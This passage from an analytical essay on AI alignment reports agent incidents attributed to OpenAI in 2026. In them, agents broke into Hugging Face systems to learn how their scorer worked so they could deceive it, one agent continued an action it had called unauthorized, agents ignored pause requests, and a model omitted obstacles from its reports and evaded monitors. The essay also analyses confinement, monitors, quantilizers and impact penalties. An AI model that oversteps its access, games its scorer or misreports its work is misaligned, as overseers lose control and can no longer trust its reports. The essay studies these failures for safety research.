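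METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they had read a description of ExploitGym that led them to expect the scorer to reject any answer not obtained in the intended way, and many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve that way.

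Their expectation was wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the answer, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Several people have offered a reassuring interpretation. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do. Greenblatt reports that the agents seemed only rarely motivated to deceive humans. The setting also matters, because OpenAI had asked the models to break into software, though not software belonging to others.

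The argument from omitted values does not depend on malice, so the absence of malice here does not weaken it. The agents also did not simply misunderstand their task. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then gave the goal as a reason to continue. This is a clear example of what defenders of premise 2 had long said, that a system could understand what people wanted and still do something else.

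OpenAI also traced part of the behaviour to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. In an earlier case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. The reward depended on the finished software and had no term for how the agent produced it. This is an omission in the sense of premise 2, though a much narrower one than leaving out beauty or boredom.

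### One goal or many habits

Bad behaviour alone does not support premise 1, and the evidence for a fixed objective is thin.

The Hugging Face agents come closest to maximising a fixed goal. Hundreds of them worked for days towards the same end, a passing score, and overcame many obstacles. Some began to acquire access and information that might help the whole group, much as Omohundro's theory of instrumental goals would predict. The agents' persistence is hard to reconcile with Hägele and colleagues' expectation that AI failures will look like industrial accidents.

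But the agents' goals also changed easily. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from other agents as one of four causes of the incident, and says the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. One agent hesitated because the action it was considering would cause unauthorised harm, until another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This is odd for an agent that wants only to pass its own task, although some of these agents already expected the scorer to disqualify them and so had little to lose.

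All of this took place within a single evaluation. To show that a model has one fixed goal, researchers would need to find the same goal in very different situations. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on the puzzles when told firmly not to. This does not rule out a fixed goal, because an agent that cared only about its score might also obey if strict wording led it to expect a penalty for cheating.

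Studies disagree about whether learning to cheat leads a model to other misconduct. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments also became misaligned in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes this effect as strong and consistent, but its own experiment found very little of it. Its model learned to cheat in some contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar ones, but its character hardly changed outside situations where it could easily get more reward. One difference is that Anthropic had also trained its model on artificial documents, while the later experiment used only reinforcement learning.

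Even the Anthropic result would not establish that the model has a single fixed goal. A person who starts cheating at work and then lies to his friends may have become less honest in general, without one aim behind both. On present evidence, it is safer to say that training on rewards with loopholes produces a habit of seeking reward, which depends heavily on context and sometimes spreads to other situations.

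### How soon people noticed

Researchers found most of the failures in this section because they were looking for them, and could then change the reward, the instructions or the model. This supports the optimistic view that developers can correct omissions as they appear, provided they notice them in time.

Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to look for cheating in the transcripts of their experiment. The models detected 86% to 89% of cases on the puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the more complicated repairs. In one missed case, an agent had justified its cheating as a way to keep the software compatible with older versions, and the model checking its work accepted that justification.

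Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams observed an agent using a message board, and others getting unauthorised internet access, in late May. In early July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. Staff rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board, and restarted the evaluations without realising what the agents had been doing. The attack followed within days. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, almost eight weeks after the first observation.

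In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. The events of July weaken that inference, because OpenAI observed misconduct but did not stop it. METR also warned that a future model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Distinguishing that model from one that had really improved would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release does not provide.

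## Restraining what the agent can do

If people cannot count on noticing an agent's misconduct in time, they can try to limit the harm it can do. The oldest proposals of this kind leave the objective unchanged and restrict the agent from outside. A maximiser can only choose from the plans available to it, so a restriction that removes the harmful plans protects an omitted value even if nobody has thought of that value.

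Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this *capability control*. Its main forms are:

- Confinement. The agent runs on an isolated computer with few channels in or out, which keeps it away from resources that people depend on.
- Answering questions only. The system, which Bostrom calls an *oracle*, gives advice, and people decide whether to act on it.
- Withholding computing power or information. With less of either, the agent finds fewer and worse plans. An agent that knows little about its supervisors will also find it harder to deceive them.
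- Automatic alarms. Software watches for forbidden activity or a sudden gain in ability, and shuts the agent down before the damage spreads.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also mentions limiting how far ahead an agent can plan. A factory planner that looks only a week ahead has no reason to spend a year buying up land, though it may still kill the river within that week.

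Bostrom recommends such limits only as a supplement to giving the agent good goals.

### What a limit costs

Removing a limit can raise an agent's expected score by at most the difference between its best expected score without the limit and its best with it. Suppose the factory's owner forbids plan B, which would ruin the river but score an expected 200 points. If the only alternative is plan A, which scores 100, the agent could gain up to 100 points by removing the limit. If there is also a clean plan that scores 199, it could gain at most one point.

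A narrow limit that removes only the harmful plans and leaves the good ones gives an agent little reason to resist. But to set such a limit, designers have to know which plans are harmful, and they may have missed the same harms when they wrote the objective. A broad limit requires less foresight but also removes more of the good plans.

If the owner judges the factory by its output, he also loses 100 points and has the same reason as the agent to want the limit loosened. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call what people give up to make a system safe a *safety tax*. Their extreme example is a ban on building AI more capable than that of 2010. Such AI could not cause a catastrophe, but so many people would gain from breaking the ban that it would not last.

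Restraints can loosen without anyone deciding to loosen them. A manager who gets five recommendations a day from an oracle can read them all. If she gets five hundred, she will approve most of them unread, and the oracle will then have nearly as much influence as an agent that acts on its own.

Withholding information from an agent makes that information valuable to it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that did not know how their scorer worked broke into another company's systems mainly to find out. An agent that knows nothing about people will also be worse at predicting what they would object to.

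### The limit is part of the world

The limits on an AI agent consist of hardware, software and people. These are all part of the world the agent acts on, so it may be able to change them, whereas a chess player can't change the rules of chess by making a move.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) argue in *Extinction Risks from AI* that restrictions will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful agent. They use this claim as a premise in an argument about AI that pursues a goal to the extreme. One reason they give is that any restriction is part of the agent's environment, which also contains people and organisations that the agent can influence. Another is that designers don't fully understand this environment, so they can block only the routes they have thought of.

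Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the argument is sound. They assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, and add that it may never be possible to build one. So even if the argument is sound, it does not show how capable an agent must be to defeat a given restriction, which anyone relying on that restriction needs to know.

Kovarik and colleagues also explain why this would be hard to find out. A useful model would need, among other things, at least one feature that could make restrictions fail, such as a restriction that is part of the agent's environment, or facts that the designers do not know. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such feature, because its cost function fixes the feasible states in advance and the agent cannot alter it. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all the necessary features would be too complex to analyse rigorously,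 while experiments might require building increasingly powerful AI.

### Good behaviour under restraint

People usually loosen limits on an agent after it has behaved well for some time. How much they learn from its behaviour depends on which alternatives they want to rule out.

Suppose a confined agent is equally likely to be trustworthy or patient. A trustworthy agent always behaves well, while a patient one behaves well only as long as it cannot get away with misbehaving. After 1,000 days of good behaviour, the odds are still even, because both kinds would have behaved well. The record is strong evidence against a careless agent, though. An agent with a 1% chance of misbehaving each day, even in confinement, would have about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000 days without an incident.

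An agent can also seem trustworthy only because it is weak. OpenAI reports that when its earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. A later model, which could work towards an objective for much longer, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its restricted environment. The earlier models' restraint gave little indication of how a more persistent model would behave.

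This problem is worst for limits that people plan to remove. If an agent will stay confined permanently, its owners need to know only how it behaves in confinement.

### How long a limit has to hold

Defenders of capability control argue that it needs to work only for a time, or only against systems of limited ability. Few claim that it would contain a superintelligence forever. While the controls work, developers can look for omissions in the objective, study the agent and improve the next version. Garriga-Alonso is optimistic about correcting mistakes as they appear, an approach that does not require any safeguard to be perfect as long as no single failure is fatal.

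How long a limit remains adequate depends on how quickly agents improve. Suppose a limit works for agents up to eight times as capable as today's. If capability doubles every year, the limit will last three years, and if it doubles every four months, one year. In practice nobody knows how capable agents can become before a limit stops working, so developers may discover that they have passed that point only when the limit fails.

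This is still a serious reply to premise 6, because it changes what "dependably" has to mean. A restraint with a known range could be dependable within that range, as a bridge with a weight limit is. But nobody can yet calculate that range for a confined AI the way engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear.

### Several layers

Developers can also combine several unreliable safeguards. Suppose each of three safeguards fails one time in ten, and disaster requires all three to fail. All three will fail together one time in a thousand (0.1³) if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always coincide, in which case the second and third safeguards add nothing.

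Real safeguards will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose one shared cause, such as an agent far more capable than anyone expected, would defeat every layer at once. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, and failures with any other cause are independent. The chance that every layer fails is then:

| Chance of the shared cause | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
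| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If three layers of safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, a 1% chance of a shared cause that defeats them all makes them about eleven times as likely to fail together. Doubling the number of layers hardly helps if the same cause defeats the new ones too. Developers would do better to add one layer that the shared cause does not affect.

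Dung and Mai examined how far this problem affects seven techniques for making AI safe, considering seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They looked at training and design methods and left out monitoring and similar controls, so their results bear only indirectly on confinement and alarms. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on people's ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on the supervision of a weaker system. Dung and Mai judge that five of the seven conditions threaten all three:

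- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- Narrow training on something harmful, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model behaves well in training and applies what it learned dangerously elsewhere.

Dung and Mai call these judgements highly exploratory, and counting conditions does not give a probability. But they plausibly attribute the overlap to all three techniques building on the same standard way of training language models. In their analysis, the techniques with the fewest weaknesses were expensive and departed from this standard training. They also thought two moderately priced techniques might cover most of each other's gaps. In one, AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In the other, researchers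 adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

Bostrom suggests that people build several slightly different oracles and look at an answer only if all of them agree. This would catch an error peculiar to one oracle, but not one they all learned from the same text.

Multiplying probabilities also leaves out that an agent may try again. With a one in a thousand chance of success each time, an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failed attempt sets off an alarm and staff stop the agent, it gets only one. Alarms are therefore worth more in combination with confinement than on their own, provided that people respond to them. (Whether an agent would let people switch it off is a separate problem.)

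### A system that only explains

Bengio and colleagues propose a more thorough version of the oracle, called *Scientist AI*. They would train it to explain the world without giving it any goal to pursue in it. One part would generate theories that account for its data, and the other would use these theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each possible answer. Scientists could use the system for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely.

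Even a system that only makes predictions might affect the world. A forecast that a candidate will win an election could change how people vote, and a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. Bengio and colleagues propose a fixed training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world. They also propose asking the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence.

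A Scientist AI would supply only the probabilities of outcomes (P) in the formula for expected utility. It would have no utilities (U), the scores given to those outcomes, so it would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

But a user can supply the rest by writing a score for factory output, asking the system to predict the outcome of each of a thousand plans, and having a simple program carry out the plan with the highest score. The combination is an agent that maximises a fixed objective, and it would ruin the river for the same reason as before. The user has a commercial motive to build it, because it saves him from choosing the plans himself.

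This objection is less damaging than it first appears, because an agent that maximises output may have a reason to hide what will happen to the river, whereas a Scientist AI that worked as planned would honestly answer anyone who asked. The danger would then come from users who do not ask or do not care, and laws and inspections can do more about them than about a machine that deceives its owner.

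Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI partly because they expect that people may build agents "despite the risks". It could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that each action an agent proposes would cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability is above a threshold. Somebody would have to decide which harms to check for, and if the list omitted harm to rivers, the guardrail would allow plan B. Still, a guardrail only needs to recognise unacceptable outcomes, which is easier than ranking all outcomes by everything people value.

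Dung and Mai think the main weakness is the safety tax. For the foreseeable future, they expect systems trained this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary language models, so developers will have strong incentives to use the ordinary ones. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able to accept this loss of capability than private companies. They also doubt that leaving out goals is enough to make very capable systems safe. Agency might emerge without anyone intending it, and even a superintelligent chatbot that starts without goals might manipulate people or help those who misuse it. However, pretending to share human goals arguably requires agency, so a system without agency should not be prone to such pretence.

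### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's response to its security failures in 2026 is an example of restraint. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, the company announced stricter security for training, which it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reports that the measures would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run gained access to the live internet, although OpenAI had meant to restrict it to a stored copy of web pages. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's report on the incident and says that OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training,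 evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The reward in this run had correctly penalised the behaviour, so the cause was not simply an omission from the objective.

The pause lasted 11 days, during which OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them out of their restricted environments. However, OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is modest evidence for layering safeguards, since monitoring still offered some protection where confinement had failed. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access.

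According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, a pilot review by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, earlier in the year also found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

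OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Nearly two months later, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, a few days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

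OpenAI said it had given the new model its strongest safeguards yet. But its safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also says the model was worse in some ways than GPT-6 Astra, the previous release. The new model was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Each change makes good behaviour under observation weaker evidence of how the model behaves when unobserved.

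The pause and the cancelled release applied only to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of keeping a dangerous system under control, there would be a 40% chance that at least one failed.

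## Restraining how hard the agent pursues its goal

A confined maximiser still tries as hard as ever to reach the highest score. Other proposals change how the agent chooses, so that it settles for a plan with less than the highest score. Gao and colleagues' experiments give some reason for hope, because their models improved under moderate optimisation of a faulty proxy and got worse only with further optimisation.

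### Goals that an agent can finish

The simplest proposal is to cap the objective, so that the agent gains nothing by exceeding a target. Suppose an objective gives 1 to any outcome with at least 100 paperclips and 0 to every other outcome. Once the agent has made 100, further paperclips add nothing, but it can never be quite certain that it has made 100. If it is 99% sure, its expected utility is 0.99. Recounting the paperclips, making spares and guarding the pile might raise this to 0.999. The objective doesn't count any harm these precautions do to others, so a maximiser will take them all and then look for further precautions. In Neth's example, an agent that got no credit for happiness above 3 would stop at 3, but only because the example contains no uncertainty.

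A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people make decisions. With a threshold of 0.95, the paperclip agent can stop at an expected score of 0.99 and leave the pile unguarded.

But a satisficer has no reason to avoid extreme plans either. Building a second machine that maximises paperclips would also score above 0.95, so that plan meets its standard just as well as making 100 paperclips and stopping. Its choice depends on which acceptable plan it considers first. "Build a maximiser" might come early in the search, because it is short to state and leaves the difficult planning to another machine.

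### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, proposed in a 2016 paper, favours ordinary actions over extreme ones. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, illustrates the danger of extreme actions with the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. A maximiser would pursue that goal even if doing so crashed the market.

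A quantilizer starts from a *baseline*, a probability distribution over actions that people trust, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks the actions by the proxy objective, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the baseline probabilities. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the traders. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the traders might have taken.

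This rule limits the expected harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the baseline, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total baseline probability of q, so making their probabilities add up to 1 means dividing them by q. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows, no action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

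Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the baseline. If traders' actions cause a disaster one time in a million and q is 1%, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most one time in ten thousand.

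The proof makes no assumption about what the harm is, so the guarantee also covers values the designers forgot, and they don't need to list everything people care about. No other rule with the same protection achieves a higher expected proxy score. To limit every possible kind of harm in this way, a rule must keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q. Within that limit, a rule gets the highest expected score by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as allowed, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

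Best-of-n sampling, one of the methods Gao and colleagues studied, has a similar property. A language model generates n answers and the best one is returned, so a particular answer can be returned only if it is among those n. The chance of this is at most n times the chance on a single attempt. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore makes a given harmful answer at most 100 times as likely.

### Where the guarantee runs out

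The guarantee is useful only if harmful actions are rare enough in the baseline. If one trader in 50 does something that could ruin a market, a quantilizer with q = 1% might do so every time, because the guarantee only limits the probability to 100 times the baseline's, and 100 times 1/50 is more than 1.

Carey works out when a quantilizer is guaranteed to beat plain imitation. He divides true performance into the explicit score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and this loss averages k under the baseline, then

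true performance ≥ (average score of the top fraction) − k/q

Suppose traders earn 50 points on average and the best tenth of their trades earn 90. If the hidden loss averages 2, imitation is worth 48, and a quantilizer with q = 10% is worth at least 90 − 20 = 70. If the hidden loss averages 5, imitation is worth 45 and the quantilizer's guarantee drops to 90 − 50 = 40. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only imitation has any guarantee, because the traders may be doing something valuable that the score ignores, and the quantilizer may discard exactly those actions.

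Repeated use also weakens the protection. If each decision carries a one in ten thousand risk of disaster, ten thousand independent decisions carry a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1% for the traders themselves. The risk can grow faster if the harm requires a series of steps. With q = 10%, each step can become ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten steps can become ten billion times as likely. Designers can avoid this by applying the rule once to whole policies instead of to each step, but then they need a trustworthy distribution over policies.

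Finally, quantilizing reduces performance. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model's imitation of a good person as the baseline. A single sample from this baseline is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Suppose one in a billion plans drawn from the baseline would solve such a problem. With q = 1%, the quantilizer would choose such a plan at most once in ten million tries. For success to be likely, q would have to be around one in a billion, and the guarantee would then not limit the risk of a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the baseline.

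Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards:

- A car had to get out of a valley, but its reward was for moving to the right. The maximising agent stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go to the finish.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its reward was for leaning forward. The maximising agent leaned until it fell over.
- A pinball player had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but its reward was the score alone. The maximising agent trapped the ball.

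The quantilizers learned from 380 to 3,835 recordings of people attempting each task. They did better than the maximising agent on all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only with q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee, so the theory did not predict where the method would work best. This may be partly because the quantilizers had only samples from the baseline and could only approximate the correct distribution.

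### Aiming for a target

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that do not maximise at all. Instead, they have *aspirations*, which are goals expressed as constraints. The basic algorithm, described in *aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, provably makes the expected value of some quantity equal to a target if the target is feasible.

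In each situation, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve. It can hit any target between them by choosing randomly between actions with the right probabilities. If one action leads to an expected 60 paperclips and another to 140, tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected 100. After each step, the agent sets a new target for the situation it has reached, so that the targets across the possible situations average out to the original one.

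Such an agent has no reason to seek ever greater certainty or make extra paperclips, since exceeding the target is as much a failure as falling short. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. It also notes that, with a single quantity, setting the later targets differently turns the agent into a quantilizer.

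However, a target for the expected score constrains an agent only loosely. An agent could achieve an expected 100 paperclips by taking a one-in-ten-billion chance of making a trillion. Such a target also gives no weight to omitted values. In the factory example, an agent with a target of 150 could toss a coin between plan A (100 points) and plan B (an expected 200), and the river would die half the time. With a target of 110, the river would die one time in ten. Modest targets help here, but only because a harmless plan comes close to meeting them. The project's researchers do not claim that giving up maximising is enough for safety. They also study general safety criteria that an agent could use to choose among the many ways of meeting its target.

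### Penalising side effects

With an *impact penalty*, the agent still maximises its score, but the score is reduced when it changes the world. Ideally, the penalty covers the full state of the world, including the attributes that the proxy omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* shows that any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility if the agent must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level and the proxy scores the remaining attributes as people would with the omitted ones at those levels.

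In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, this rule would stop the agent at the same point as his "chill optimization", just after it had used up the spare resources. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to make an agent leave a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged. Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of impact that do not require a list of those attributes.

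Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach:

penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(0, R(s′, x) − R(s, x))

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the state used for comparison, and x runs over all |S| possible states. R(s, x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent could get from s to x. Suppose states differ only in whether the factory is running and whether the river is alive, and that R is 1 for a reachable state and 0 for an unreachable one. While the river is alive, all four states are reachable. If the agent kills the river, it can no longer reach the two states with a living river, so the penalty is 0.5. Switching the factory off incurs no penalty, because the agent can switch it on again.

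This penalty measures how irreversible a change is but not how much it matters. If we add a letter that is either intact or burnt, there are eight states, and burning the letter makes four of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5, the same as for killing the river. The designers must also decide how heavily to weigh the penalty against output. Plan B beats plan A by 100 points, so the agent spares the river only if they multiply the penalty by more than 200.

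*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and two colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a set of N auxiliary objectives. One form of the penalty for an action a is

penalty = (1/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the best total that the agent could then expect under auxiliary objective i. The penalty counts gains as well as losses. Disabling an off switch would improve the agent's prospects under almost any objective, so the agent pays for doing it. This makes the penalty a direct response to instrumental goals such as resources and continued operation. But if none of the auxiliary objectives depends on the river, killing it may leave every Qᵢ the same and cost the agent nothing. An omission in the proxy can therefore reappear as an omission in the penalty.

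### What to compare with

Both penalties compare the agent's effects with something else, and each obvious choice can go wrong.

A penalty that compares the world with its starting state counts every change against the agent, whoever causes it. The agent may then stop townspeople from building a bridge.

Measuring the agent's impact against what would have happened if nobody had switched it on solves that problem, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns its reward by curing a patient who would otherwise have died. Once it has the reward, it can reduce its impact penalty by letting her die.

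If impact is instead measured against doing nothing from this moment on, the cured patient is safe, because she will live if the agent does nothing. But if the agent has accidentally started a fire, putting it out counts as an impact and letting it burn does not, because the fire will spread if the agent does nothing.

Designers can choose the comparison that suits each case, but they must then know which changes people would want to keep, and the penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. This approach may work well enough for a household robot with few, familiar possible side effects. For an agent that can act across a whole economy, the penalty is another proxy, and the agent will pursue its goal at the expense of whatever the penalty fails to measure.

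### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

AI developers already use two restraints of this kind. One penalises a model during training for moving too far from a base policy, such as the behaviour it learned from human text. The other, *early stopping*, ends training before the model has fully optimised its reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that both can be seen as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment, and that both reduce the value an AI system can produce.

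Their third theorem is about the first kind. The agent chooses a distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is the base, an even mixture of the policies that would be best for someone with no information about the world or about what people want. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from P₀, and λ sets how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues call the theorem "Goldilocks' Law", and it is more encouraging than their results on how many bits a safe objective needs. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit, combined with some λ above zero, makes the agent do better on average than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that the policies in the base are not certain to be equally good.

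The theorem does not apply to every proxy, and it does not show how to find the right λ. Both limits matter in Cross and colleagues' railway junction example, where the agent gives a train crash the highest score. The formula above produces the Boltzmann optimiser used in that example, with λ as its optimisation power. When all four states were equally likely at the start, even slight optimisation pressure did harm, and the expected human score had fallen from 0.50 to 0.49 at λ = 1.

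Now suppose the base policy is more careful, so that a crash begins with a probability of 1% and the other three states with 33% each:

| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of a crash | Expected human score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |

Moderate pressure now helps, because it moves the agent away from the mediocre states faster than it makes a crash likely. But designers who saw only the agent's own scores could not tell where to stop, because those scores keep rising throughout. Anyone who would give crashes a lower human score than the one used in this example would want to stop earlier.

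Early stopping has the same difficulty. In 2023 Jacek Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in a simplified class of decision problems, but to use it designers must know a limit on how far the proxy differs from the true reward. Without that limit, they can use Neth's method and stop when people see things getting worse, which may be too late if the harm is slow to appear.

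### When errors are extreme

How much optimisation is safe depends on how often the proxy is very wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They ask what happens when someone keeps only the options with the highest M.

If G and ξ are independent and both follow a normal distribution, stricter selection keeps raising G, because large errors are so rare that a very high M usually means a high G. But suppose G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but more common than in a normal distribution. As selection becomes stricter, the average of G then rises at first but later falls sharply, until it is no higher than under random selection. It falls because almost all the top scores come from huge errors.

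From this case El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be, which depends on the correlation ρ between proxy and goal:

smallest safe fraction ≈ √(1/ρ² − 1)

| Correlation between proxy and goal | Smallest safe fraction |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.99995 | 1% |

These limits are surprisingly strict, but they do not hold for every heavy-tailed error. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy remains an excellent guide however strong the selection. In another example, where the goal's tail was heavy but thinner than the error's, the decline began only when selection was strict enough to keep about one option in four million.

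Errors that depend on the goal can do more damage. If they have the heaviest tails where outcomes are worst, the expected value of G can fall without limit as selection becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user, with a proxy that underestimated how much past recommendations would change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on it.

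Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this dependence in more detail. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, maximising the proxy still raises the goal, even if the goal and error are correlated. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so maximising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Designers would therefore need to know how the error relates to what people want, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

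Heavy tails can also defeat the usual penalty for leaving the base policy. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that with a heavy-tailed reward some policy always combines an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a low penalty and a low true reward. To see how, suppose the base policy gets a proxy reward above x with probability 1/x³, and that these rewards come entirely from errors. A new policy raises that probability to 1/√x and otherwise behaves as before:

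| Proxy reward (x) | New probability | Gain in expected proxy reward | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | about 10 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.03 |

The gain rises and the penalty falls with each row down the table, so a maximiser will keep moving down whatever weight designers give the penalty. On the last row, the agent behaves normally 99.9% of the time. If its errors in the other 0.1% are harmless, its true reward hardly changes, but people get nothing from the optimisation. If the errors are disasters, even 0.1% is far too often.

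*Correlated Proxies* recommends a different penalty, the *chi-squared divergence*, and applies it to the situations an agent gets into and not only to its separate actions. On the three rows of the table, this divergence is roughly 10,000, 100 million and a trillion, so it rises much faster than the proxy reward. It also leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let r, which must be positive, be their correlation there. Then

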